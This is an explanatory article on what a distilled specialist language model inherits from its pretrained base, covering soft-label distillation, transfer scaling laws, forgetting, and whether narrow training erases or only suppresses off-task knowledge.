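# General knowledge that a distilled specialist model inherits from its pretrained student

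## What does a pretrained student already know before it is distilled?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its outputs depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model only to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text. The result is a base model. Chat assistants and most other commercial systems are base models that have been trained further.

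A specialist is a model for one task or domain, such as Python programming or radiology reports. Developers often make small specialists by distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) answers many requests from that task or domain and a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate the answers. The requests make up the transfer set, and anything outside the domain they cover is off-task.

A pretrained student starts from the weights of a base model, so it already has whatever that model learned in pretraining. A from-scratch student starts from random weights and learns everything from the narrow training. Pretrained students are more common. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that today's domain-specific models are typically general models fine-tuned (trained further) on a particular task, with some exceptions.

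### Soft labels and written answers

The standard form of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A network first computes a raw score, or logit, z_i for each possible answer i, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, so that unlikely answers get a visible share of the probability. The probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers carry information. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an image classifier gives a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still far higher than its chance of being a carrot. A soft label, meaning the teacher's whole distribution, keeps this information, which a plain label ("BMW") leaves out.

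The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

L = α · T² · (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − α) · (−log r_c)

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for answer i at temperature T, q_i is the student's at the same temperature, and r_c is the student's probability for the correct answer c at temperature 1. The first term trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, and the second trains it to predict the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the second term. Gradients from soft labels shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes. If there are no correct labels, the second term drops out, so a transfer set can consist of unlabelled inputs.

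In a language model the "answers" are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the loss applies at every position in the text. Computing this loss requires the teacher's probabilities. Developers without access to them use a simpler form of distillation. They have the teacher write out its answers, then train the student to predict that text token by token, exactly as in pretraining.

A specialist can get off-task knowledge from its teacher's soft labels as well as from its own pretraining. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a large one on handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because of its built-in bias against answering "3". When the researchers raised that bias value by 3.5, the errors on 3s fell to 14, so the student recognised 98.6% of them without ever having seen a 3. It had learned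 about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave for other digits. Anyone who finds off-task knowledge in a pretrained student therefore has to ask whether it came from the teacher or from pretraining.

The same paper also describes an early case of specialists starting from pretrained weights. For an internal Google dataset of 100 million images, Hinton and colleagues started each specialist network with a generalist's weights, then adjusted them slightly by training on examples drawn half from the specialist's own classes and half from the rest of the data.

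### The contents of a small base model

Here, a model "knows" something if it gives the right answer under some prompt. What a small base model knows depends first on its pretraining data, and the best-documented current example is Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pretraining set of about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. It includes books, code, science and mathematics, text that another model extracted from PDF documents, and trillions of tokens of synthetic textbooks, instructions, code snippets and questions with answers. The first stage of pretraining uses over 30 trillion tokens and covers language and general world knowledge. The second uses about 5 trillion and leans towards science, code and reasoning, and a short third stage uses long documents.

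Every Qwen3 model went through this training, including the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the small models can't hold everything they have processed. Because the mixture includes synthetic data, a modern base model has also been trained on many questions and instructions before anyone fine-tunes it.

Other developers disclose less. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind lists web documents, code, images and audio, with a cut-off of January 2025, and mentions filters against unsafe text. It gives no token count and reports scores only for the versions with further training. For Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8 family, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) cites a blog post and notes that arXiv, a public server for research papers, had no technical report on the family as of November 2026. Mistral, a French company, used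 a different method in *Ministral 3* (2026). It pruned a 24-billion-parameter model (deleted the least important parts) and then distilled the original into what was left, using only 1 to 3 trillion tokens.

The table gives scores for base models in the relevant range. MMLU is a four-option exam across dozens of academic subjects, so guessing earns 25%. TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options, and MBPP consists of short Python problems. The MMLU and MBPP figures for Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 come from the Qwen3 report. The Gemma 3 token counts are second-hand, from *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) for the 1B model and *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) for the 4B. Everything else comes from Mistral's report.

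| Base model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | TriviaQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 trillion | 52.8 | – | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36 trillion | 62.6 | – | 55.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 73.0 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 76.9 | 63.9 | 69.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 1–3 trillion, after pruning | 70.7 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1–3 trillion, after pruning | 76.1 | 68.1 | 70.0 |
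| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 26.3 | – | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 59.5 | 64.0 | 46.4 |

These numbers are rough. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, Gemma 3 4B scores 56.9 in Alibaba's tests and 62.6 in Mistral's. The numbers are also somewhat dated. Qwen reports a score of 79.1 for its newer Qwen3.5 4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, though that model had further training after pretraining. VentureBeat notes that the small Qwen3.5 models were also released in base versions, which developers can start from.

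A model with 4 billion parameters correctly answers nearly three quarters of the questions on a university-style exam, writes working Python for two thirds of the problems it gets, and has some command of dozens of languages. A developer who distils it into a radiology specialist starts with these abilities.

Small models seem to lose isolated facts sooner than they lose the ability to pass exams. Mistral's pruned models allow a fairly clean comparison because they all descend from one 24B parent. The 3B model keeps 87% of the parent's score on MMLU (70.7 against 81.0), 75% on TriviaQA (59.2 against 79.3), and 64% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries (21.9 against 34.4).

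A model can be strong in one kind of general knowledge and weak in another, so the choice of base model affects which knowledge the specialist inherits. In Mistral's tests, Qwen3 4B beats Gemma 3 4B by 13 points on MMLU-Redux but loses to it by 11 on TriviaQA. Alibaba's heavy use of synthetic questions and textbooks to train Qwen3 might explain part of the difference, but nobody has isolated the cause.

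A pretrained student may already be a distilled general-purpose model, so some of the knowledge a specialist inherits from it may come from an earlier teacher. Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 are two examples. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which concerns specialists for industrial 3D printing, describes Gemma 3's pretraining as distillation from a larger model.

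### Fifty million tokens against 36 trillion

Suppose that the transfer set, with the teacher's answers, comes to 50 million tokens. The size is an assumption, equivalent to 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. If the student is a Qwen3 base model, then

50,000,000 / 36,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000014

or one token of distillation for every 720,000 of pretraining. Three passes over the set would make it one in 240,000. Against Ministral 3's 1 to 3 trillion tokens the ratio is between one in 20,000 and one in 60,000, and that flatters the distillation set, since the count leaves out the parent's own pretraining. For a from-scratch student, all of the exposure is distillation.

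The ratio shows where the model's exposure came from, but not how much knowledge survives, because a token's influence on the final weights depends on when it is used and how large the training updates are. The narrow data come last, and a small amount of late training can change a model a great deal. Alibaba trained its largest model with reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers) on only 3,995 problems, and its score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, also uses relatively little data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 37.5 billion post-training tokens for SmolLM3, against 11.2 trillion in earlier training, and 45 billion for Olmo 3 7B, against about 6.1 trillion. In both cases post-training used less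 than 1% as many tokens as earlier training, yet it changed the model's default behaviour.

Exposure isn't knowledge at the other end either. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) includes tests of three SmolLM2 base models. The one with 135 million parameters saw about 2 trillion tokens and the one with 360 million saw about 4 trillion, and both score 25 on MMLU, which is what guessing gets. The 1.7-billion-parameter model saw 11 trillion and scores 50. Size and data change together here, so the comparison can't separate them, but trillions of tokens clearly don't guarantee a passing grade. (The smallest model still answers 64% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science test, so a score at chance on a hard exam doesn't mean an empty model.)

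### Knowledge that does not show

A latent capability is something a model does not do by default but does after a change of prompt, more sampling or brief further training. In a small example from the digit experiment, the student could distinguish 3s from other digits but didn't label them "3" until someone adjusted one number.

A base model prompted with only a question may well continue with more questions, because many web pages do. Testers therefore put a few solved examples before the question, and the model completes the pattern. The MMLU and TriviaQA scores in the table all use five such examples. More sampling means letting the model try a question repeatedly and counting a success if any attempt is right. Alibaba does this when it reports results over 64 attempts.

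Other knowledge appears only after post-training. The Gamayun paper compares the MMLU scores of base models with those of their post-trained versions. Llama 3.2 1B rises from 31.2 to 45.6, and Gemma 3 1B from 23.0 to 39.8. Gemma's base model showed no knowledge that the exam could detect. Its short post-training may have uncovered knowledge it already had, or taught it something new, since post-training data can contain facts and exam practice. Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B, which already score 60.0 and 50.1 as base models, gain nothing. This is consistent with post-training mostly teaching weak models how to handle the exam format, but it is far from proof.

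A better test is relearning speed, or how little training restores an ability compared with what a randomly initialised model needs to learn it. If the pretrained model needs a few hundred examples and the random one needs millions, the knowledge was very probably in the weights all along. The comparison matters most after narrow training, when off-task scores drop. This drop is called forgetting, whatever its cause. An ordinary test gives the same low score whether the knowledge is suppressed (still in the weights but unused) or erased (no longer there).

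Who can recover the knowledge also depends on how it is recovered. Anyone who can send the model text can change the prompt, while further training requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. That requirement is hardly a barrier for models with public weights, such as the Qwen3-Base models from 0.6B to 14B that *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests.

### The safety case for narrow specialists

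Most developers want specialists because small models are cheap to run, but some researchers also want them because they might be safer. Michaud and colleagues point out that a coding assistant doesn't need to know about Roman history, recipes or medical diagnostics, and that this extra knowledge is a risk as well as a waste. A narrow system may have fewer dangerous capabilities, particularly those relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its inner workings may also be easier to understand, and its properties easier to verify. Their most speculative argument is that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so an economy of narrow tools instead of general agents could lower the risk that people lose control of AI.

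These arguments are reasonable for a system that really is narrow, but none of them is about training data. A model with nothing about pathogens in its weights can't help a bioterrorist, however he phrases the request or retrains the model. It is much less reassuring if a model merely never mentions pathogens while reading radiology reports, and anyone trying to understand or verify that model still has to deal with whatever else its weights contain. Much of the safety case therefore depends on whether knowledge has been erased or only suppressed. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test their narrow language models outside the chosen domain.

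The usual recipe for a specialist model controls the transfer set used for distillation but doesn't change the 36 trillion tokens the student was pretrained on. Whether the safety case applies to the resulting model depends on whether narrow training data makes a model narrow, which is an empirical question.

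## Why do developers start from a pretrained student?

Developers have started specialists from a general model's weights since distillation took its current form. Hinton and colleagues built their image specialists this way for two reasons. They wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. The specialists were prone to this because so much of their training data came from one group of easily confused classes, such as different types of mushroom. They also wanted to reuse the generalist's detectors for low-level features, which all the specialists needed. The generalist had taken about six months to train, but starting from its weights, each specialist took a few days instead of many weeks.

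Hinton and colleagues advised against making the specialists much smaller to reduce overfitting, because a small network would lose the help it gets from modelling all the other classes. On this view, knowledge outside the specialty improves performance within it. They did not train the same specialists from random weights, though, so they could not tell how much starting from pretrained weights helped.

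Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that starting weights matter much. They trained a speech-recognition network on 3% of the usual data, about 20 million examples. It classified 44.5% of the sound frames correctly when trained with ordinary labels and 57.0% with a teacher's soft labels. Training on the full data with ordinary labels gave 58.9%. The soft labels nearly made up for the missing data, so perhaps a good teacher can also make up for a lack of pretraining.

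### Students of a pretrained teacher

Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) tested that idea in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*. Their teacher was BERT-Large, a Google model with 340 million parameters that had learned to fill in missing words in general text before it learned the task. Its answers might therefore have passed on whatever was useful in pretraining. The students came in 24 sizes, from 4 to 110 million parameters. They are tiny by today's standards and sort text into categories instead of writing it, so the results are mostly of historical interest. But the design separates the teacher's contribution from that of the students' own pretraining.

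One recipe distilled a teacher into a student with random weights. Another pretrained the student on books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples without a teacher. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, pretraining plus fine-tuning beat distillation by 12% on average. On RTE, a similar task with only 2,500 labelled examples, it won by 8%. On Amazon book reviews, distillation won by 3%. The transfer set for the reviews held 8 million examples, all from the same domain as the task. For the other two tasks, it held 1.3 million sentence pairs, many of them from related datasets.

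None of these figures isolates the effect of the starting weights, because the two recipes also use different task data. On the book reviews, the pretrained student learned from 50,000 labelled reviews, and the randomly initialized one learned from 8 million reviews with the teacher's labels. A fair test gives the pretrained student the teacher's labels too. Turc and colleagues did this, and it was the best recipe throughout. On the book reviews, a pretrained student with 11 million parameters matched the teacher after training on 5 million reviews, while a randomly initialized student needed 110 million parameters and all 8 million reviews.

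Pretraining also made the students less dependent on a good transfer set. When the researchers replaced the book reviews with Wikipedia paragraphs, the pretrained students lost less than the randomly initialized ones, which did 1.8% worse than students trained on the labelled reviews alone, without the teacher.

Some students received only pretrained word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words or pieces of words. On MNLI, these students got less than 24% of the benefit of full pretraining, so most of the benefit must have come from the pretrained layers above the embeddings.

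Some of a pretrained student's advantage comes from extra training of a different kind, and would exist even if the pretraining text were narrow. Turc and colleagues pretrained students only on the MNLI transfer set, then distilled them on the same sentence pairs. These students still did better than students that went through only one of the two steps. (The average margin of 2.2% is over pretraining plus fine-tuning, so it measures what the teacher added. There is no such average for what the pretraining added.) Predicting missing words apparently teaches a model things about sentences that it can't learn from a teacher's labels.

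A result with a much larger student looks similar. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) compares students distilled straight from the base weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with students that first went through ordinary fine-tuning on the same training set. The fine-tuned students did better at most data sizes between 10,000 and 939,000 examples, though their lead narrowed as the data grew. They also got more training, which could explain some of that lead. All the students were pretrained, so the comparison doesn't show how a student without pretraining would have done.

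Recent studies don't always test students that start from random weights. *KDFP* (2026) considers two kinds of student, one made by removing layers from the teacher and one with its own pretraining. The cut-down students did so badly on the available training budgets that the main results leave them out. When researchers do test students with random starting weights, those students usually do clearly worse. *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes shrinking multilingual models into small models for one language. Students that started from random weights did significantly worse than students that started from weights copied from the teacher. A student with copied weights lost only a little when the researchers dropped distillation, so in that setting most of its performance came from the copied weights.

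### What pretraining is worth in narrow data

All of this concerns students with limited task data. A developer with enough domain text might hope to skip pretraining. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues at Apple give an idea of how much is enough in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024). They trained models with 126 million parameters, without a teacher, to predict text in nine domains, including legal texts, medical abstracts and parliamentary proceedings. Some models started from random weights, while others were first trained on C4, a large collection of filtered English web text.

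The table gives average perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | No domain data | 1 million tokens | 8 million tokens | 64 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M parameters, random start | – | 227.1 | 45.6 | 17.6 |
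| 126M parameters, pretrained | 33.0 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 |
| 771M parameters, pretrained | 28.1 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

A student trained from scratch on one million tokens of legal text, about ten books, is useless. With eight million tokens, it is still worse than a web model with no training in the domain. With 64 million, it reaches 17.6, roughly what the pretrained student reached after one million, but the pretrained student is still well ahead when it also trains on 64 million. Grangier and colleagues call 17.6 acceptable, which makes 64 million tokens the nearest thing in their data to a threshold for specialist-only training. The transfer set of 50 million tokens assumed in the previous section would fall just short of it.

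Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, had already turned this kind of comparison into a formula. Working at OpenAI, they trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model they asked how much additional Python a fresh model of the same size would need to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

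D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with a billion parameters and 200 million characters of Python, which is about 50 million tokens at four characters each. Then

D_T = 19,000 × (2 × 10^8)^0.18 × (10^9)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 31 × 2,630 ≈ 1.6 billion characters

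The pretrained model performs as if it had trained on almost nine times as much Python as it really did. With a million characters of Python, the factor would be about 600. The formula is rough, however. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it gives a factor of a little under 500, while Hernandez and colleagues read about 1,000 off their measured curves.

Because α is well below 1, D_T grows much more slowly than D_F, so pretraining matters less as the narrow data grow. It matters more for larger students because β is positive. With the amount of Python held fixed, larger models trained from scratch stopped improving once the data ran short, while larger pretrained models kept improving. A developer who wants a capable specialist from a small transfer set faces the same shortage of data.

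Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining on English web text came from the English, not from the small amount of Python such text contains. They tested this by adding Python to the pretraining text, as 0.3% of the total. If stray Python had explained the benefit, this should have roughly doubled the effective data, but it multiplied the effective data by 4.5. Pretraining on a mixture of text and other programming languages helped more than English alone, by about a factor of ten for a model with no fine-tuning on Python.

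These experiments cover one pair of domains and use plain next-token prediction, without a teacher. With soft labels, the amount of narrow data that pretraining replaces could be quite different.

### Billions of characters of code

The formula holds only when narrow data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as no more than a tenth of what a model of that size needs to get within 1% of its best possible loss. With plentiful data, pretraining could hurt performance. Their smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better at Python when trained from random weights than from pretrained ones once they had more than 100 million characters of data. Giving the pretrained models 10 or 100 times the data that a fresh model needed did not close the gap. The researchers called this ossification because they thought pretraining could set the weights so firmly that they no longer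 adapted well. They didn't check whether better training settings would prevent it, and they thought large models might behave differently.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment with Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. The researchers had 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They expected that starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's general model, would help because users would describe programs in English. To their surprise, the pretrained start brought no improvement, and they thought this might be because the Python dataset was so large. They used it anyway because it made training converge faster. They published no figures for this comparison.

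The transfer formula predicts something close to that. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the size of the largest Codex model, and 159 billion characters of Python, it estimates that pretraining is equivalent to about 13 billion additional characters, or 8% more Python. These inputs are far outside the range used to fit the formula, so the agreement is only suggestive.

Later evidence on code favours the pretrained start somewhat more. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the developers of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, got better results for a given budget by fine-tuning the general model Llama 2 on code than by training the same architecture on code alone. This is consistent with the Codex result, because a pretrained model that converges faster will be ahead if the budget runs out before the model trained from scratch catches up. The budget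 presumably excludes Llama 2's own training.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a different formula, for the loss itself, based on experiments with a model of 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia family:

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

In this formula, p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss that no model can avoid. A, α and β are again fitted constants, but their values differ from those above. The new term, G, is the transfer gap. As pretraining grows without limit, the term with p vanishes but G stays, so only data from the domain can reduce the loss further. G should be small for a domain that resembles the pretraining text and large for one that doesn't. According to the study, another form of equation might fit better, but the idea of a gap fits the rest of the evidence. Broad pretraining can cheaply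 replace a limited amount of domain data, but beyond that a developer needs the domain data itself.

Developers therefore need enormous amounts of domain text to train a specialist from scratch without losing much. This is easier for code, because GitHub holds so much of it, than for radiology, where few hospitals could assemble 159 gigabytes of reports.

### Hard tasks built from easier ones

It appears that narrow data cannot always replace pretraining, however much of it there is. Michaud and colleagues built a narrow task that networks did not learn at all when they trained only on that task.

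The task is based on parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. Each input has 64 random task bits and 4 control bits, which indicate which parity to compute. Each control bit has its own set of 4 task bits, and the sets don't overlap. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its set, which gives four simple tasks. If all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all four sets together, or 16 bits. This composite task stands in for the narrow skill that a developer wants. The input doesn't show which task bits belong to which set, so the network has to learn this from examples.

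Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the composite one. The networks learned the simple tasks first, and 27 went on to learn the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples.

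The structure of parity explains this. A network that has identified 15 of the 16 relevant bits still can't do better than chance, because the last bit flips the answer half the time. Training works by small improvements, and almost none are available until the network has found all 16 bits. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64 but only about 635,000 ways to choose 4, so a network can learn each simple task on its own. Once it has learned all four, the composite task reduces to the parity of their results.

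Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, which fits this explanation. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task from the mixed data, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

If real skills have this structure, even the largest practical amount of narrow training data can be too little, and a developer who wants the skill has to train on something broader first. But Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad body of text.

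The four simple tasks that helped in this experiment were the components of the hard one, and the experiment gives no evidence that unrelated tasks would also have helped. By analogy, a Python specialist might need arithmetic, logic and enough English to read comments. A developer who knew the components of a skill could in principle train on only those. But nobody has such a list for programming or radiology, and a base model supplies the components along with everything else.

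### The same budget spent on Python

Michaud and colleagues also compared starting points on a realistic task, predicting the next token in Python files from GitHub. They made small Python models in three ways. The first method trained a model on the files from random weights. The second did the same but added soft labels from a teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. The third pruned Llama 3.2 1B, which is already pretrained, and trained the remaining network on Python to recover the lost performance. The researchers then compared how much Python data each method needed to reach a given loss at a given model size.

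The pruned models needed substantially less. Pruning damaged them badly at first, but a modest amount of further training repaired the damage. One model that had lost half of its neurons and a fifth of the width of its main internal channel returned to the original loss after 5,365 steps. For a developer with a general model and a limited supply of Python code, this is evidence that keeping the pretrained weights, even heavily pruned, is better than starting from scratch with a much larger teacher.

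The researchers call the finding tentative. They did not adjust the training settings for each model size, so every model in the comparison probably performs below its best, and their data count excludes what Llama 3.2 1B had already processed. A more important limitation is that the comparison doesn't include the usual way of making a specialist, which is to train an unpruned, pretrained student with a teacher. The pruned models were pretrained but had no teacher, while the distilled models learned from a teacher without being pretrained first. Turc and colleagues had found that combining pretraining and distillation worked best for small classifiers, but the Python experiment doesn't show whether that holds for language models that write code. It also doesn't show how much general knowledge the pruned models kept, because it included no off-task tests.

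### The price of a better start

Grangier and colleagues tested the usual recipe, in which a pretrained student learns from a larger teacher fine-tuned on the domain. This student did significantly better than one without a teacher, provided the teacher had been pretrained enough. But the gain looked poor once they counted the compute used to train the teacher, and another method did better. For this method, they sorted C4 into 1,024 clusters of similar documents and measured how often texts from the target domain fell into each. They then pretrained a small model on web text drawn in those proportions, so that a medical specialist, for example, would get a much larger share of medical pages than the web contains on average. After fine-tuning, this gave the best small models in the study. With only a million tokens of domain data, they beat the general model with six times as many parameters.

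The students with more selective pretraining made better specialists than the students with general pretraining. Pretraining on a large amount of text that resembles the domain is therefore a better start than pretraining on the broadest possible mix, if a developer can find enough of that text and pay for the training.

For DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), researchers took the domain data that developers usually save for fine-tuning and included it as a small proportion of the pretraining data, repeated 10 to 50 times. In chemistry, music and mathematical proofs, this produced better specialists than standard pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The gains were largest in domains far from ordinary web text, where a model with 1 billion parameters beat a conventionally pretrained one with 3 billion. The models pretrained with domain data also kept more of their general abilities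 after fine-tuning.

Both methods require a new pretraining run for each specialist, and few developers would find that worthwhile. According to *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists who want to classify reports of conflict, a few hours of fine-tuning bring most of the improvement. Further pretraining on domain text adds less, and pretraining from scratch on such text adds less still and costs far more. The guide suggests that the more expensive options are likely to be worthwhile mainly where the vocabulary is specialised and rare on the web, as in historical diplomatic correspondence.

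Grangier and colleagues put the economics in one line. For N specialists, the total cost is

C_total = C_generic + N · C_specialization

In their experiments, general pretraining of the small model took up to 530 hours on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning it on a million tokens took about a minute. Pretraining on text selected for one domain took up to 130 hours and has to be repeated for each new domain. At these upper limits, pretraining on selected text takes less total time for up to four specialists, and the general model takes less from the fifth on. Fifty specialists would take about 531 hours with the general model and 6,500 with selected text. A developer who downloads someone else's base model also skips the 530 hours, so each specialist takes about a minute of computing instead of up to 130 hours.

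## Why does training on narrow data leave other knowledge in place?

A minute of fine-tuning can turn a general model into a specialist, and most of what that minute does to the model's other knowledge follows from the loss. Distillation minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i)

where θ stands for all the weights, x_1 to x_N are the inputs in the transfer set, and ℓ measures how far the student's answer to x_i is from the teacher's. Suppose the transfer set consists of radiology reports. Two students that give the same answers about radiology have exactly the same loss, even if one can list the Roman emperors and the other can't. Nothing in the training favours the student that knows less.

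Off-task answers can still change, because the same weights produce every answer. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each training step. After one small step, the student's output f on an off-task input x′ changes by roughly

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · ∇f(x′) · ∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and ∇f(x′) is the direction that raises the off-task output fastest. If the two directions are at right angles, the off-task output does not change. Otherwise it changes, and the loss does not penalize changes that make it worse.

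If this account is right, adding off-task answers to the loss should prevent the damage. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting web text. Adding a penalty for any change in its predictions on such text almost eliminated the forgetting. The penalty worked about as well on text that the model had generated itself, so a developer doesn't need the original pretraining data. Specialist models are usually trained without this penalty, though, so they keep off-task knowledge only to the extent that training happens not to change it.

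### A model with two weights

A model with two inputs and two weights shows how training on narrow data can leave other knowledge in place. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose pretraining has left the weights at (2, 5). The input (1, 0) stands for the narrow task, and (0, 1) stands for everything else. The teacher's answer to (1, 0) is 3, and the student's is 2. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The second input is 0, so only the first weight changes, and training ends at (3, 5). The off-task input (0, 1) still gives 5.

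A student that starts from (0, 0) ends at (3, 0) and outputs 0 for the off-task input. Both students output 3 on the task, so no test on the task can distinguish them.

(Many recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, a practice known as weight decay, which would pull the unused 5 towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay setting of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, it would lose about 0.1%.)

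Real inputs on different subjects overlap. A radiology report and a history book, for example, share grammar, numbers and a lot of vocabulary. To represent this overlap, we can change the training input to (1, 0.5) and the target to 6. The pretrained student first answers 4.5, which is 1.5 too low. Each training step now moves the second weight half as far as the first, and the student ends with weights of (3.2, 5.6). The student that starts from zero ends with weights of (4.8, 2.4).

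The starting point still affects a student's answers after training. For the off-task input, the pretrained student gives 5.6, close to its original 5, while the from-scratch student gives 2.4. But the overlap has also moved the pretrained student's answer by 0.6, although no training example covered that input. If 5 was correct, this change is forgetting. The from-scratch student's 2.4 comes entirely from overlap, so a non-zero off-task answer isn't in itself evidence of pretraining.

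For a single training input x with target t and starting weights w₀, the off-task answer to x′ changes by

(t − w₀·x) · (x·x′) / |x|²

or 1.5 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6 in the example. The first factor is the student's error before training, and the rest measures overlap. Interference is therefore small when the student was nearly right to begin with, or when the two inputs have little in common.

### Where the analogy stops

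The two-weight model's inputs are fixed, so the overlap between them never changes. A deep network computes internal features from the text, and training changes both those features and how much they overlap. It also has no separate weight for Roman history. Almost every weight contributes to many kinds of answer, so perfect isolation like that in the first example is unlikely.

The learning rate also has no effect on where the two-weight model ends up, as long as training converges, but it does matter in a slightly deeper model. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied a network in which each weight is the product of two trainable numbers. They took a pretrained network and trained it on a task that needed only some of its features. A large learning rate wiped out many of the pretrained features that the task didn't need. A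 small learning rate fitted the task equally well but kept the network closer to where it started.

Another difference is how much spare capacity the network has. Two weights can satisfy two independent constraints, but fitting a third means giving up some of the fit to the first two. A large network normally has capacity to spare, but a small one with a lot of pretraining may not. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish, with their penalty in place. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English, while one pretrained on 17,000 could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Qwen3 0.6B was pretrained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, which suggests that the smallest modern students may also have little spare capacity. However, it is a hundred times larger than the models in this experiment,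 and a narrow transfer set probably requires less capacity than a new language.

Finally, a deep network can suppress an ability without erasing it, by still computing a result in its early layers but discarding it before the output. The two-weight model can't do this, because if its second weight falls to 0, the 5 is lost.

### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, looked for such hidden abilities in networks small enough to analyze in detail. The networks were transformers, the type behind today's language models. The researchers built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a program directly into weights, so they knew exactly what those networks could do. They trained others on strings of letters from a formal grammar. Each string began with tokens that specified a task and a letter,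 such as "count" and "a", and ended with the answer.

In the main experiment, a network learned several tasks in pretraining, including counting the letters a, b and c. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b. They varied the share of pretraining counting questions that were about b, from 0.1% to 30%. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, they also planted a shortcut by giving every string one more b than a, so a network could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

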